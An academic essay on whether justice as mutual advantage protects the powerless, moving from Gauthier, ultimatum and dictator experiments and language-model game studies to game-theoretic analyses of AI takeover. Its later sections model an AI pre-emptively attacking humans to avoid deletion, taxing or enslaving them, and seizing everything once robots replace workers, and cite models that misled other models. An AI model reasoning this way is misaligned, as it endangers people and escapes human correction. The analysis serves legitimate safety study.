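In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest without letting the strong benefit from their strength. Nash's 1953 theory lets threats of harm affect the starting point of a bargain, but Gauthier starts from what each party would have if no one had gained by making someone else worse off. With only two parties, this is roughly what each would have if they had never interacted.

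In the earlier example of a strong and a weak side sharing 100, Gauthier's bargain starts from the 80 and 10 that they make alone, even if the strong side could seize everything. His rule for dividing the gains, as Koons (1994) describes it, makes the smallest relative benefit to any participant as large as possible. Each side could gain at most 10, so the rule gives each 5, for a split of 85 and 15. A strong side that could seize everything and make 100 without help would therefore give up 15 by accepting Gauthier's rule.

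One of his arguments for accepting it is that agreements based on force don't last. In his example, masters spend a great deal on forcing slaves to work. Both groups could gain if the masters freed the slaves in return for a promise to keep serving on slightly better terms, because nobody would then have to pay for coercion. But once the masters have given up their power to coerce, the former slaves have no reason to keep the promise. Anyone who wants willing cooperation must therefore leave the gains from force out of the bargain.

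Another argument concerns character. Gauthier calls people *constrained maximizers* if they keep fair agreements with others like themselves, even when they would gain more by cheating. He assumes that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their character imperfectly but better than by guessing. People are therefore most likely to be seen as constrained maximizers if they are.

Suppose a fair deal is worth 6 to the strong side, cheating on a deal is worth 10, and having no deal is worth 2. If others make deals with an honest party 80% of the time but only 30% of the time with a party that pretends to be honest, honesty is worth 5.2 on average and pretending is worth 4.4. But if the strong side grows powerful enough to get 5 without a deal, honesty is worth 5.8 and pretending is worth 6.5. In this example, pretending is better once having no deal is worth more than 3.6.

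So both arguments give the strong side a reason to accept Gauthier's rule only while it gains enough from partners who cooperate willingly. The masters need workers, but a fully dominant party doesn't need anyone's promise to cooperate. Vanderschraaf, quoted in Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022), makes a more general criticism. He thinks Gauthier's starting point already contains much of the morality that the bargain is meant to produce, because it assumes secure property, which is one of the main benefits of cooperation.

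Gauthier accepted that, under his theory, animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He told readers whose moral intuitions conflicted with this to ask how much weight such intuitions can have if morality must fit within rational choice.

### A rule that covers people who cannot repay

Many critics, including the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, think a theory that leaves out the people who most need protection can't be a theory of justice. This is the *Vulnerability Objection*. Eriksson points out two relevant ways people can be vulnerable. They may be unable to contribute anything others want, or unable to harm others.

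Vanderschraaf replies that the objection relies on an assumption that mutual advantage theorists can drop. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he calls this assumption the *Contribution Requirement*, which says that only those who can and do contribute to the gains from cooperation have a claim to a share of them. He supports his reply with the Provider-Recipient game, a model in which self-interested people share with partners who can do nothing for them.

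People meet in changing pairs over many rounds, and no round is known to be the last. Each person is randomly active in some rounds and inactive in others. An active person is either a provider, who produces a good and offers the partner a share, or an active recipient, who can destroy the good by refusing the offer. An inactive person can only take what the provider chooses to give.

People are innocent until they offer an innocent partner less than half, and guilty from then on. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients, who can refuse, accept any offer from an innocent provider and refuse any offer from a guilty one, however generous. Someone who cheats an innocent inactive partner will therefore get nothing as a recipient, and will lose the good as a provider whenever the partner is active.

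If everyone follows these rules, everyone does better than if providers kept everything or shared only with active recipients. Sharing works like insurance, because half a good is worth more to someone who has nothing than to someone who already has the other half. Vanderschraaf shows that even a provider who meets only inactive partners, and so always has to give despite facing no risk of refusal, benefits from the rule if they are inactive themselves more than 29.29% of the time.

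This figure follows if satisfaction rises with the square root of one's share, so that half a good gives 0.7071 of the satisfaction of a whole one. Suppose also that the person is a provider in every active round. Sharing then yields 0.7071 in every round. If providers instead kept everything when they met an inactive partner, the person would get 1 in active rounds and nothing in inactive ones. Sharing is better once more than 1 − 0.7071, or about 29%, of rounds are inactive.

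### Would self-interested people choose such a rule?

Sugden explains the idea with a simpler game. Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some communities held voluntary collections for a sick colleague. Suppose there are ten workers, and one of them, chosen at random, falls sick in each round. Each of the others can give 1, which is worth 3 to the sick worker. Two of the ten can never give anything. Workers who refuse to give lose their right to help until they next contribute, but the two who can't give always keep theirs. The average gains per round are then as follows:

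| Who gets help when sick | Worker who can give | Worker who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Only workers who can give | 1.4 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Helping everyone is stable once it is the rule. A worker who refuses to help one of the two saves 1, but has a one in ten chance of falling sick in the next round and missing help worth 21, an average loss of 2.1. The worker therefore does better by helping as long as the scheme has at least about an even chance of continuing. If six of the ten could never give, the other four would gain nothing by helping everyone and would do better to refuse.

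Eriksson objects that the eight who can give do better still by leaving the other two out, getting 1.4 rather than 1.2. The threat of losing help explains why nobody breaks the more generous rule once it exists, but not why self-interested people would adopt it, since the same threat could enforce almost any other rule. If nobody could tell who was permanently unable to give, people would have to help everyone or nobody, but severe disability is usually easy to identify. Eriksson argues that Vanderschraaf, by dropping the Contribution Requirement, brings in a moral assumption of his own, which is what he accuses Gauthier of doing.

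She also considers whether the vulnerable contribute more than people think. Someone who can't walk is less disabled in a city with ramps, and Stephen Hawking contributed a great deal to physics. Others may contribute by being trusting or loving, or by obeying the law. But each of these arguments would include only people whose contribution is worth more to others than their share, and someone who could do no damage by breaking the law contributes little by obeying it.

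Sugden agrees that the workers who can contribute gain nothing from the two who can't, so he doesn't call the relationship mutually advantageous. Two farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest, but neither would make that agreement with someone unable to work. He thinks people could still come to include the vulnerable. The rule "every healthy worker should contribute" easily turns into "every healthy worker should contribute if able," and refusing to help someone who can't contribute would seem inhumane. Once the wider rule exists, self-interest supports it and people feel obliged to follow it. Sugden doesn't see why it would matter whether we call it a rule of justice.

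Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, helps show how much the game proves. Critics may claim that a mutual advantage theory can't protect the vulnerable, doesn't guarantee their protection, or probably won't protect them. One example in which it protects them refutes the first claim. But no example can provide a guarantee, and Van Schoelandt thinks defenders of the theory have to argue that a guarantee is too much to demand. Anyone who believes that justice requires equal concern for everyone in every situation will find that answer inadequate.

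The game may be better at explaining why people share than at showing that they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* distinguishes these two uses of game theory. Eriksson suggests that people evolved a general habit of helping because it wasn't worth the effort to work out who would never be able to repay.

However we use it, the game works only if the helpers have something to lose. Every worker who can give help may also fall sick and need it. Someone who never fell sick would give up 0.9 a round and get nothing back, and losing the right to receive help would not punish them. In Vanderschraaf's game, the same is true of a provider who never needs to receive anything and whose goods nobody can destroy. Other people who may one day need help could still make such a person contribute, but only if they could withhold something else worth more than 0.9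 a round.

The Melians made a similar argument when they told the Athenians that Athens might fall. In 405 BC Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet, and the historian Xenophon writes that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because people expected to suffer what they had done to Melos and other cities. Sparta's allies Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens, but the Spartans refused. The Athenian envoys had been too confident about the future, but the Melians' argument would have given them no reason to spare Melos if Athens really had been safe for good.

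### Duties that rest on what someone is

In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that theories of this kind are wrong to base a person's claims to justice on their power to help or harm others. In what he calls *subject-centred justice*, claims depend instead on features of the person unrelated to bargaining strength, such as having needs or being able to make choices. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Barry likewise contrasts justice as mutual advantage with justice as impartiality, which consists of rules that nobody could reasonably reject, whatever their power.

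John Rawls took a position between these views. He wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which he says that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. But he thought of society as a system of cooperation, and he set aside people whose disabilities were too severe for them to take part in it. His theory therefore protects people with weak bargaining positions more clearly than people who have nothing to bargain with.

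Kantian theories apply directly to Hume's creatures, because Hume says they are rational. Formosa writes in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics* that human beings have dignity, or absolute worth, because of their capacity for rational agency. He argues that vulnerability matters too, since people can develop and use that capacity only under certain conditions. If so, the creatures' weakness would add to what we owe them. Taking their land would be theft, however kindly we treated them afterwards. In Barry's case, humans would have the same claim against the more advanced species.

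If worth depends on rational agency, as this approach holds, it isn't obvious what we owe to newborn babies, people with advanced dementia or animals. A theory based on needs or on the capacity to suffer covers them more easily, but its supporters then have to say how much each being's needs count. It is also unclear whom Vanderschraaf's theory covers once he drops the Contribution Requirement. He concludes that its real danger is including too much, since it might require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals.

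Defenders of mutual advantage theory raise a different objection, that subject-centred justice requires the strong to accept a claim about other people's worth that they may reject. Vanderschraaf considers it a great advantage of his own approach that it assumes so little about people's beliefs and motives. A strong party that denies that rational agency has any special worth may be making a moral mistake, but the weak cannot penalize it for that mistake.

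This objection is weaker when one party is fully dominant, because mutual advantage theory then gives the weak no means of enforcement either. The theories still differ over whether the weak have suffered an injustice. On Barry's and Buchanan's views, Athens wronged the Melians no matter how safe it was from retaliation, though that would have helped the Melians only if the Athenians had cared about doing wrong.

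## Can a moral appeal move someone with nothing to fear?

In Plato's *Republic*, the character Glaucon claims that people are just only when they can't get away with injustice. He tells of a shepherd, traditionally called Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would behave exactly as an unjust one would.

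Socrates spends much of the rest of the book answering him. He argues that in a just person reason governs anger and appetite, while a tyrant who does as he pleases is a slave to his appetites and the most miserable of men. On this view, the ring protects its wearer from other people but not from the harm injustice does to his soul. This argument would restrain a dominant party only if wrongdoing damages that party in the same way.

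The "sensible knave" in Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, so he generally keeps the rules but breaks them when he can gain by it without doing much harm to society. Hume thought that such people often overreach and get caught, and that they give up peace of mind for "worthless toys and gewgaws". But he admitted that anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer will probably not find one convincing. Unlike the knave, who has to choose when to break the rules, a party that nobody can punish has no reason to limit itself to exceptions.

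### Must a reason connect with a motive?

Hume's admission raises the question of whether the knave has a reason to be honest that he is ignoring, or no reason at all. Bernard Williams (1979) argued in *Internal and external reasons* that people have a reason to do something only if it would serve something they already care about. Among the things people care about, he included loyalties, emotional reactions, values and long-term projects, as well as selfish desires.

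People can be wrong about their own reasons. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he doesn't. People can also fail to see reasons they have. Someone who vividly imagines the results of a plan may find that he no longer wants to go through with it.

Williams's opponents believe in *external* reasons, which apply to people whatever they care about. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about the army. Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and that only something that motivates a person can do that. Recognising the reason would therefore have to motivate Owen, and he would have to recognise it by reasoning correctly,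 not by being swayed by rhetoric. But reasoning has to start from motives he already has, so he can reason his way to joining the army only if those motives support it, in which case the reason was internal all along.

Williams concluded that we can truthfully call a selfish person cruel or inconsiderate, but that calling him irrational is usually "bluff". Harrison and Craig (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, point out that he took the same view of prudence, holding that people have a reason to care about the distant future only if they have a certain kind of psychology. This weakens even the Melians' appeal to self-interest, which assumed that the Athenians cared what would happen to Athens long afterwards.

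Many philosophers think Williams's argument fails. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, calls it "perplexingly weak" as people usually interpret it, though he thinks they have all misunderstood it. Christine Korsgaard makes the Kantian objection that Williams takes for granted what reasoning can do. If reason itself requires us to respect other people, any rational agent can reach that conclusion, whatever motives it starts with. According to Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Michael Smith accepts most of Williams's account but adds that good deliberation makes our desires systematically justifiable. Smith thinks this makes the demands of reason the same for everyone. Hills doubts that rational deliberation has to include this extra step.

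Suppose a king whom nobody can depose wants a village's land. If Williams is right, the villagers should look for something the king already values, such as his reputation for mercy, his religion or his memory of a poor childhood. They may succeed, because he may care about more than he realises. If he cares about nothing relevant, they have no argument left. If Korsgaard is right, the king is making a mistake in his reasoning, but the villagers still need him to correct it. Smith's view is the most hopeful for the weak because, if it is right, a superior agent that reasoned better than we do would be more likely to see why it should leave the village alone. Williams allows that deliberation can change what people want and has no fixed limits, but he sees no reason why everyone should end up wanting the same things.

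All of these philosophers could agree that a moral appeal moves only someone it can motivate. We need experiments to find out how often such appeals can motivate people who have nothing to fear.

### When the other side cannot refuse

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer as little as possible. Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first experiment in 1982, and people did not play that way. On average, proposers offer 40–50% of the sum, according to the survey by Güth and Kocher (2013), *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. Responders almost always accept such offers but refuse nearly all offers far below 20%.

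These offers don't show that proposers are fair. If responders accept an offer of 40 out of 100 nine times in ten, but an offer of 20 only four times in ten, a proposer averages 54 by offering 40 and 32 by offering 20. Güth and Kocher report that proposers earn the most by offering 40% or half, given how often people actually refuse.

In the *dictator game*, one player divides the money and the other can't veto the split. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) reports that in Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, *Dictator games*, 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the money. So most people share with someone who can't punish them, but dictators give less on average than ultimatum proposers do.

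Even dictators may worry about what others think of them. In experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues in the 1990s, giving fell by about half when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipients and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave away more than half. The recipients had no more power than before, so the increase seems to have come from knowing who they were.

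Standard dictator games also give the recipient no way to respond. Güth and Kocher therefore recommend comparing the ultimatum game with the *impunity game*, in which a recipient can turn down the money and the allocator learns of the refusal but keeps his own share. Refusing is close to making a moral complaint with no threat behind it. They conclude that recipients who can't punish can still expect some generosity.

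### Little power and none

In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) varied how much power recipients had in a modified ultimatum game. Allocators offered less as recipients lost power, but their offers rose again when recipients had no power at all. If only threats held the strong back, the powerless would have received the lowest offers.

The researchers trace this to the social responsibility allocators felt for someone with no power at all. According to *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, Van Dijk and Vermunt had similarly found that dictators felt more strongly than ultimatum proposers that they ought to share the money fairly. A weak threat may therefore be worse than none, because it makes the encounter a contest without giving the strong side much to fear. Recipients, however, preferred a little power to none and thought it would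 bring them more.

This counts against the simple claim that an appeal needs a threat behind it. But average offers are lower in dictator games than in ultimatum games, which suggests that the powerless still do worse than people with a real veto.

A more recent experiment found no such rise. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 students at a Finnish university into groups of four. In each of 20 rounds a proposer divided 100 points, keeping up to 70 and splitting the rest equally among three responders. The responders could spend up to 10 points each on trying to make the proposer lose that round's points. They lost whatever they spent, and the more they spent together, the better their chance. The researchers varied how much they had to spend to have a good chance of success:

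| Collective refusal was | Proposer kept | Each responder got |
|---|---|---|
| impossible | 48.8 | 17.1 |
| hard | 47.6 | 17.5 |
| medium | 37.4 | 20.9 |
| easy | 34.2 | 21.9 |

An equal division would have left everyone with 25 points. Proposers became more generous as soon as they learned that responders could easily refuse, and later refusals did not change their offers, so they were responding to the threat of refusal rather than to experience of it. Even when responders could not refuse, proposers gave away 51 points, though the rules required only 30.

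Responders who could do nothing got almost the same as they did when refusal was hard. Gordon and Puurtinen's design may explain why they didn't find the rise that Handgraaf found. Every responder was sure of at least 10 points, so none depended entirely on the proposer's goodwill, and a proposer may feel less responsible for one of three people than for a single person.

Power may also change what the powerful consider fair. Lois and Riedl (2022), in *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions*, found that people with more power in modified ultimatum games divided money more selfishly and took a more self-serving view of what was fair. In *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), pairs of people told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those with a stronger sense of their own power felt less distress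 and less compassion at the other's story. The king may likewise listen to the villagers but feel less than they would.

Other results are more encouraging. *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing, 2014) found that bargaining power changed what people offered but not how much they donated, which suggests that it changed their tactics rather than how much they cared about others. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009), proposers decided whether the other side could reject their offer, and most gave the other side that right.

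### When the strong may also take

The dictator game is a mild model of dominance, because the worst a dictator can do is give nothing. In the *taking game*, also called the gangster game, the recipient starts with the money and the dictator decides how much to take. If the sum is $10, giving $3 in the first game and taking $7 in the second produce the same result, so someone who cared only about the result would treat the two games alike.

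Flage combined 39 taking-game experiments covering 7,262 decisions. Dictators left recipients an average of 35.5% of the money, compared with 27.5% in dictator games. The difference is modest, and many individual studies found no difference or the opposite result. Dictators took less when recipients had earned the money. One explanation is that people feel worse about taking than about not giving. In an experiment Flage describes, dictators gave up a substantial part of their money to avoid having to take any.

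Respect for what others already have thus restrains people independently of sympathy. The restraint is limited, since the average dictator still took almost two thirds of the money from someone who had done nothing to deserve it.

In another design, the dictator still starts with the money but can also take a little from the recipient. Engel found that this option had no statistically significant effect on giving, but Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and found that it reduced giving considerably. If they are right, some dictators give mainly to avoid choosing the meanest option, and keeping everything looks moderate when taking is also possible. A dominant party can do far worse things than keep its own money, so it may think itself generous for doing very little.

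### Language models as dictators

Researchers have recently put language models in the dictator's place. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), models often showed a strong preference for fair divisions, but the standing instructions they received before the game significantly affected their choices. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) covers six games, including one in which a model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. Across these games, models that reason step by step before answering cooperated less than models that answer directly.

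The games in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had pots of $5 to $15 and a partner who could not refuse or punish. Reasoning models gave more after the researchers tried to induce sadness in them, as people tend to do when sad. The effect on other models was weaker and less consistent. An emotional appeal can therefore change a model's behavior, but so can almost anything else in its instructions.

Inequality between models also matters. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two models played a game in which their combined actions set a price that determined their payoffs. When they valued the outcome almost equally, they cooperated, and each passed up moves that would have increased its immediate payoff. When their valuations differed widely, they played selfishly, and the switch between the two behaviors was sudden. This result is only loosely related to dominance,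 because a gap in valuations is not a gap in power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) deals with power directly, and its case studies include models that exploited unequal power or misled other models.

In the studies that *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews, models usually refuse low ultimatum offers, as people do, unless their instructions tell them to act as pure maximizers. It is hard to say what this is evidence of, a question the paper also raises. Models have learned from huge amounts of human writing, including a lot about fairness and these games, so an even split may just be a familiar answer. The stakes are also imaginary. A typical prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to divide $100 and reply with a single whole number, but the model has no money before or afterwards. Flage found that even people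 take less when the payoffs are hypothetical.

None of the models was as secure as Gyges, either, because their developers could retrain or replace them even though their partners could not punish them. Giving half in a test like this does not show what a model would do if nobody could correct it and it had a use for what it gave up. Later models will also be trained differently, and studies so far have reached conflicting results on whether more reasoning makes a model kinder. These tests can show that a disposition is fragile more reliably than they can show that it will last.

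### "If you prick us, do we not bleed?"

People may be generous to the powerless partly because they can imagine being powerless themselves. In *The Merchant of Venice*, the Jewish moneylender Shylock relies on this when he tells the Christians who despise him that he has the same senses and diseases as they do, and bleeds when they prick him. Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome*, ask whether such an appeal would work between humans and artificial persons. They doubt that we can safely assume, as we tend to, that any person we met, from another planet or made of silicon, would have the same reasons to respect us as we have to respect one another. An artificial person's nature might be so different from ours that we could not live peacefully in the same place.

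An AI might have no body to injure and no childhood or old age spent depending on others, and it might be able to restore itself from a copy. Shylock's list of shared weaknesses would then describe humans but not the AI. He also threatens revenge in the same speech ("if you wrong us, shall we not revenge?"), so he appeals to fear as well as fellow feeling, and a secure superintelligence might be moved by neither.

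The experiments are consistent with this worry but don't test it. Dictators gave more when they could see who the recipient was, and people who felt powerful had less compassion. But every dictator in these studies was a human who had once been helpless and could have drawn the other role. Handgraaf's allocators felt responsible for the powerless without having to fear them, but that may have depended on their belonging to a species that raises children and cares for the sick.

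The argument undermines the sympathy that Hume relied on to protect his powerless creatures, but it does much less damage to Korsgaard's view that rational agents owe each other respect whether or not they can be hurt. Williams's account doesn't require shared vulnerability either, because a person can care about things quite unlike himself, such as a forest or a language. Training could likewise lead an AI to give weight to human welfare, and a description of someone's pain could then affect what it does even if it could never feel pain. Its developers would have to create that concern deliberately, whereas Shylock could assume that his listeners knew what it is to bleed.

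## Would a far more capable AI gain by dealing fairly with humans?

An AI that gave no weight to human welfare might still treat humans decently if it earned more from living, working people than from robbing or killing them. Self-interest would then give it a reason to cooperate, as threats do between equals. Writers who defend this idea have mostly relied on an old result in economics, that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at making everything.

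### Replacing one big fight with many small deals

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with the law as it stands. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is the philosopher who applied the theory of war to humans and AI. An AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain it whenever its goals turn out to differ from the company's, and the courts and police would take the company's side. An AI that could plan ahead would foresee this and would have a reason to disable humans first. They give the two sides these payoffs:

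| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it.

Humans could promise not to delete AI systems while still making them work. Suppose this leaves an obedient AI with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so the peace holds. But the peace depends on the exact numbers. If an unprovoked attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to share with the AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need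 more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so no division would work. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because whatever it gains comes out of the humans' share, and they would be tempted to take it back.

A contract in which each side agrees not to attack the other fails because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. For example, people might give an AI some computing power in return for a vaccine. A court can enforce a deal of that size because both parties and the court would survive a breach. In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, while an attack yields at most 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than 5,000, so neither would have gained by attacking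 at the start.

This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would only raise the number of deals needed, but that holds only if the parties are very patient. With a discount factor of 0.999 from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals is worth 3,000. Trade can match the 5,000 only if the factor is at least 0.9994. If deals happen daily, this means valuing income a year from now at about 80% of income today, which is not very demanding, but if they happen once a year, hardly anyone is that patient. Peace therefore depends on how much trade there is compared with what an attacker could seize.

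The model also gives the winner of a war 5,000 and nothing afterward, although a real winner would go on producing things. If the winner could earn 2 a round by itself, trading would add only 1 a round and would take 5,000 rounds to make up for not attacking. If it could earn 3, trading would never make up for it.

Even when trading is worth more than attacking, each side still attacks if it expects the other to. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. An AI that trades gets 6,000 if humans trade too and nothing if they attack. An AI that attacks gets 5,000 if humans trade and 1,000 if they attack. It should trade only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to think the chance is only about 17%.

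### When should AI systems get these rights?

This need for trust is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, before any AI is dangerous. If humans paid a weak AI when they could take everything it produced, they would show later, stronger systems that they mean to trade. Waiting is also risky because nobody is likely to know exactly when AI systems are about to become a threat. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the best time may be as soon as AI systems can use the rights to their own benefit.

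They take seriously the worry that people could not withdraw AI systems' rights once those systems had become part of economic life. They reply that if some AI systems tried and failed to take over, people would quickly agree to withdraw the rights. That may be correct, but it makes the rights less reassuring to an AI, which might lose them over a false alarm. Granting rights early also shows only what humans intend, not how the AI will behave once it no longer gains from trade.

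The rights might help an AI reach that point, since it could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model a war is practically certain without the rights, so the rights can at worst delay it. They admit that the delayed war could be worse for humans. To prevent this, they would not give AI systems a right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking these rules. They suggest basing each fine on how much the violation helped the AI become ungovernable, since the violation might cause no immediate harm. However, fines would not deter an AI once the courts could no longer force it to pay.

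### What happens to the bargain as AI grows stronger

Besides the gains from trade, an AI would have to consider what a war would destroy. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40% from fighting. Both would prefer a settlement that gave each of them more than that. The same arithmetic shows what happens as the AI's chance of winning rises and the war becomes less destructive (figures are shares of all resources, in per cent):

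| AI's chance of winning | Destroyed in the war | AI expects from war | Humans expect from war | Most humans could get by settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 81 | 9 | 19 |
| 99% | 2 | 97 | 1 | 3 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could defeat humans while losing almost nothing and had no use for human work. They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, because it would need to win before humans could destroy anything valuable, even out of spite. Humans could make that harder by building a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI seized power. This would hurt the AI more than it hurt humans, who can live without such chips.

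They also point to evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade. But the people in these studies had roughly equal abilities, so the results are weak evidence about how a partner would behave if it could do the other's work better and more cheaply. Even among humans, the gains from trade have not always protected the people who produced them. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims, although this damaged the country's trade.

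### Four games with an AI that feels no sympathy

Thompson asks how much of this restraint would remain if humans had no courts to rely on. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. In the two-move game, the AI trades for the zinc if humans would be better off punishing a theft than tolerating it. He then removes human advantages one at a time.

In Thompson's second game, no government can punish the AI, but other equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. If the local AI steals everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, as the German merchants moved from Bruges to Aardenburg. The AI may prefer to skim, taking enough to profit but not enough to drive people away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It limits theft only if some rival takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc, and the AIs don't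 collude.

In the third game, a single AI rules everyone and, like Olson's stationary bandit, may do better by taxing people than by ruining them. In both games, as in the earlier case of two sides that keep meeting, the AI holds back if its discounted later losses are at least as large as what it gains by taking everything now. Thompson expects an AI to meet this condition easily because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But restraint also depends on how secure the AI's position is. English kings defaulted on their loans partly because they might lose the next war, and an AI that expected a newer model to replace it within months could be just as short-sighted.

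He adds that the AI might limit its own powers, for example by fixing the tax rate in advance, to encourage people to invest. This would work only if people believed that it would not change the rate later, and a ruler with no rivals has trouble convincing anyone of that. The same reasoning covers slavery. A patient AI that owned humans would give them food, health care and education as far as these raised their output. As Thompson sees it, this protects them against needless cruelty, and it does, but not if their care costs more than their work brings in.

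In the last game, the AI has only one chance to take from humans, so it has no reason to preserve their future output. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Humans make only enough zinc for their own use, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance, and humans then produce the zinc they owe. If buying zinc is worth 5 to the AI and getting on without humans is worth 3, the AI pays in advance when its discount factor for the wait is at least 3/5.

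By Thompson's own payoffs, a patient AI in this game pays humans the full price of their zinc, while the taxing AI pays them nothing. Yet he says that humans are worse off in this game than under the taxing AI. They do so well in the game because it ends once they have delivered the zinc, so the AI can't take its payment back. An AI strong enough to rob humans at will presumably could. It could also threaten to hurt people who produced too little, which the game leaves out.

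### What Thompson's optimism depends on

He concludes that catastrophe occurs only when humans cannot impose credible sanctions, humans have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. If any of these conditions is missing, the AI stops short of taking everything.

This list leaves out the condition that the AI must later lose something by ruining humans, which mattered more than patience in the earlier repeated game. The AI would lose nothing if robots could mine as much zinc as it collects in tax.

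Patience can work against humans if the AI can eventually replace human workers. Suppose seizing everything gives it 10 immediately, then 2 a period for five periods while it builds its own mines, and 7 a period after that because its machines use the land better. Taxing humans would instead bring it 6 every period. A very impatient AI seizes everything because it wants the 10 now. A very patient one does the same because the extra 1 a period eventually outweighs its losses while building the mines. Only an AI with a discount factor between about 0.51 and 0.94 would go on taxing. Thompson's argument that a long-lived AI would be restrained therefore holds only if the AI could never do better without human workers.

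Thompson defends that assumption in a footnote by suggesting that an AI would want humans to do dull work so it could use its own computing power for something more valuable. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo made famous two centuries ago.

### Comparative advantage

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, explains the principle clearly, although he thinks it would not save us. He imagines two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

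| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours to make 30 of each without trade | Hours worked with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but it gives up 22.5 buns for every 10 hot dogs it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 15. So Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries then get what they want with less work.

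Salib and Goldstein apply this to an AI that is better than humans at every job. It could copy itself, so it would never run short of time, but it might run short of chips. Suppose the AI needs an hour of chip time to repair a server by controlling a robot, while a person needs a whole day to do the repair. The AI would rather use the chip for its own purposes, so it hires the person, provided it can pay in something it has plenty of. On this argument, a smarter AI would want human help more, because an hour of chip time would be worth more to it.

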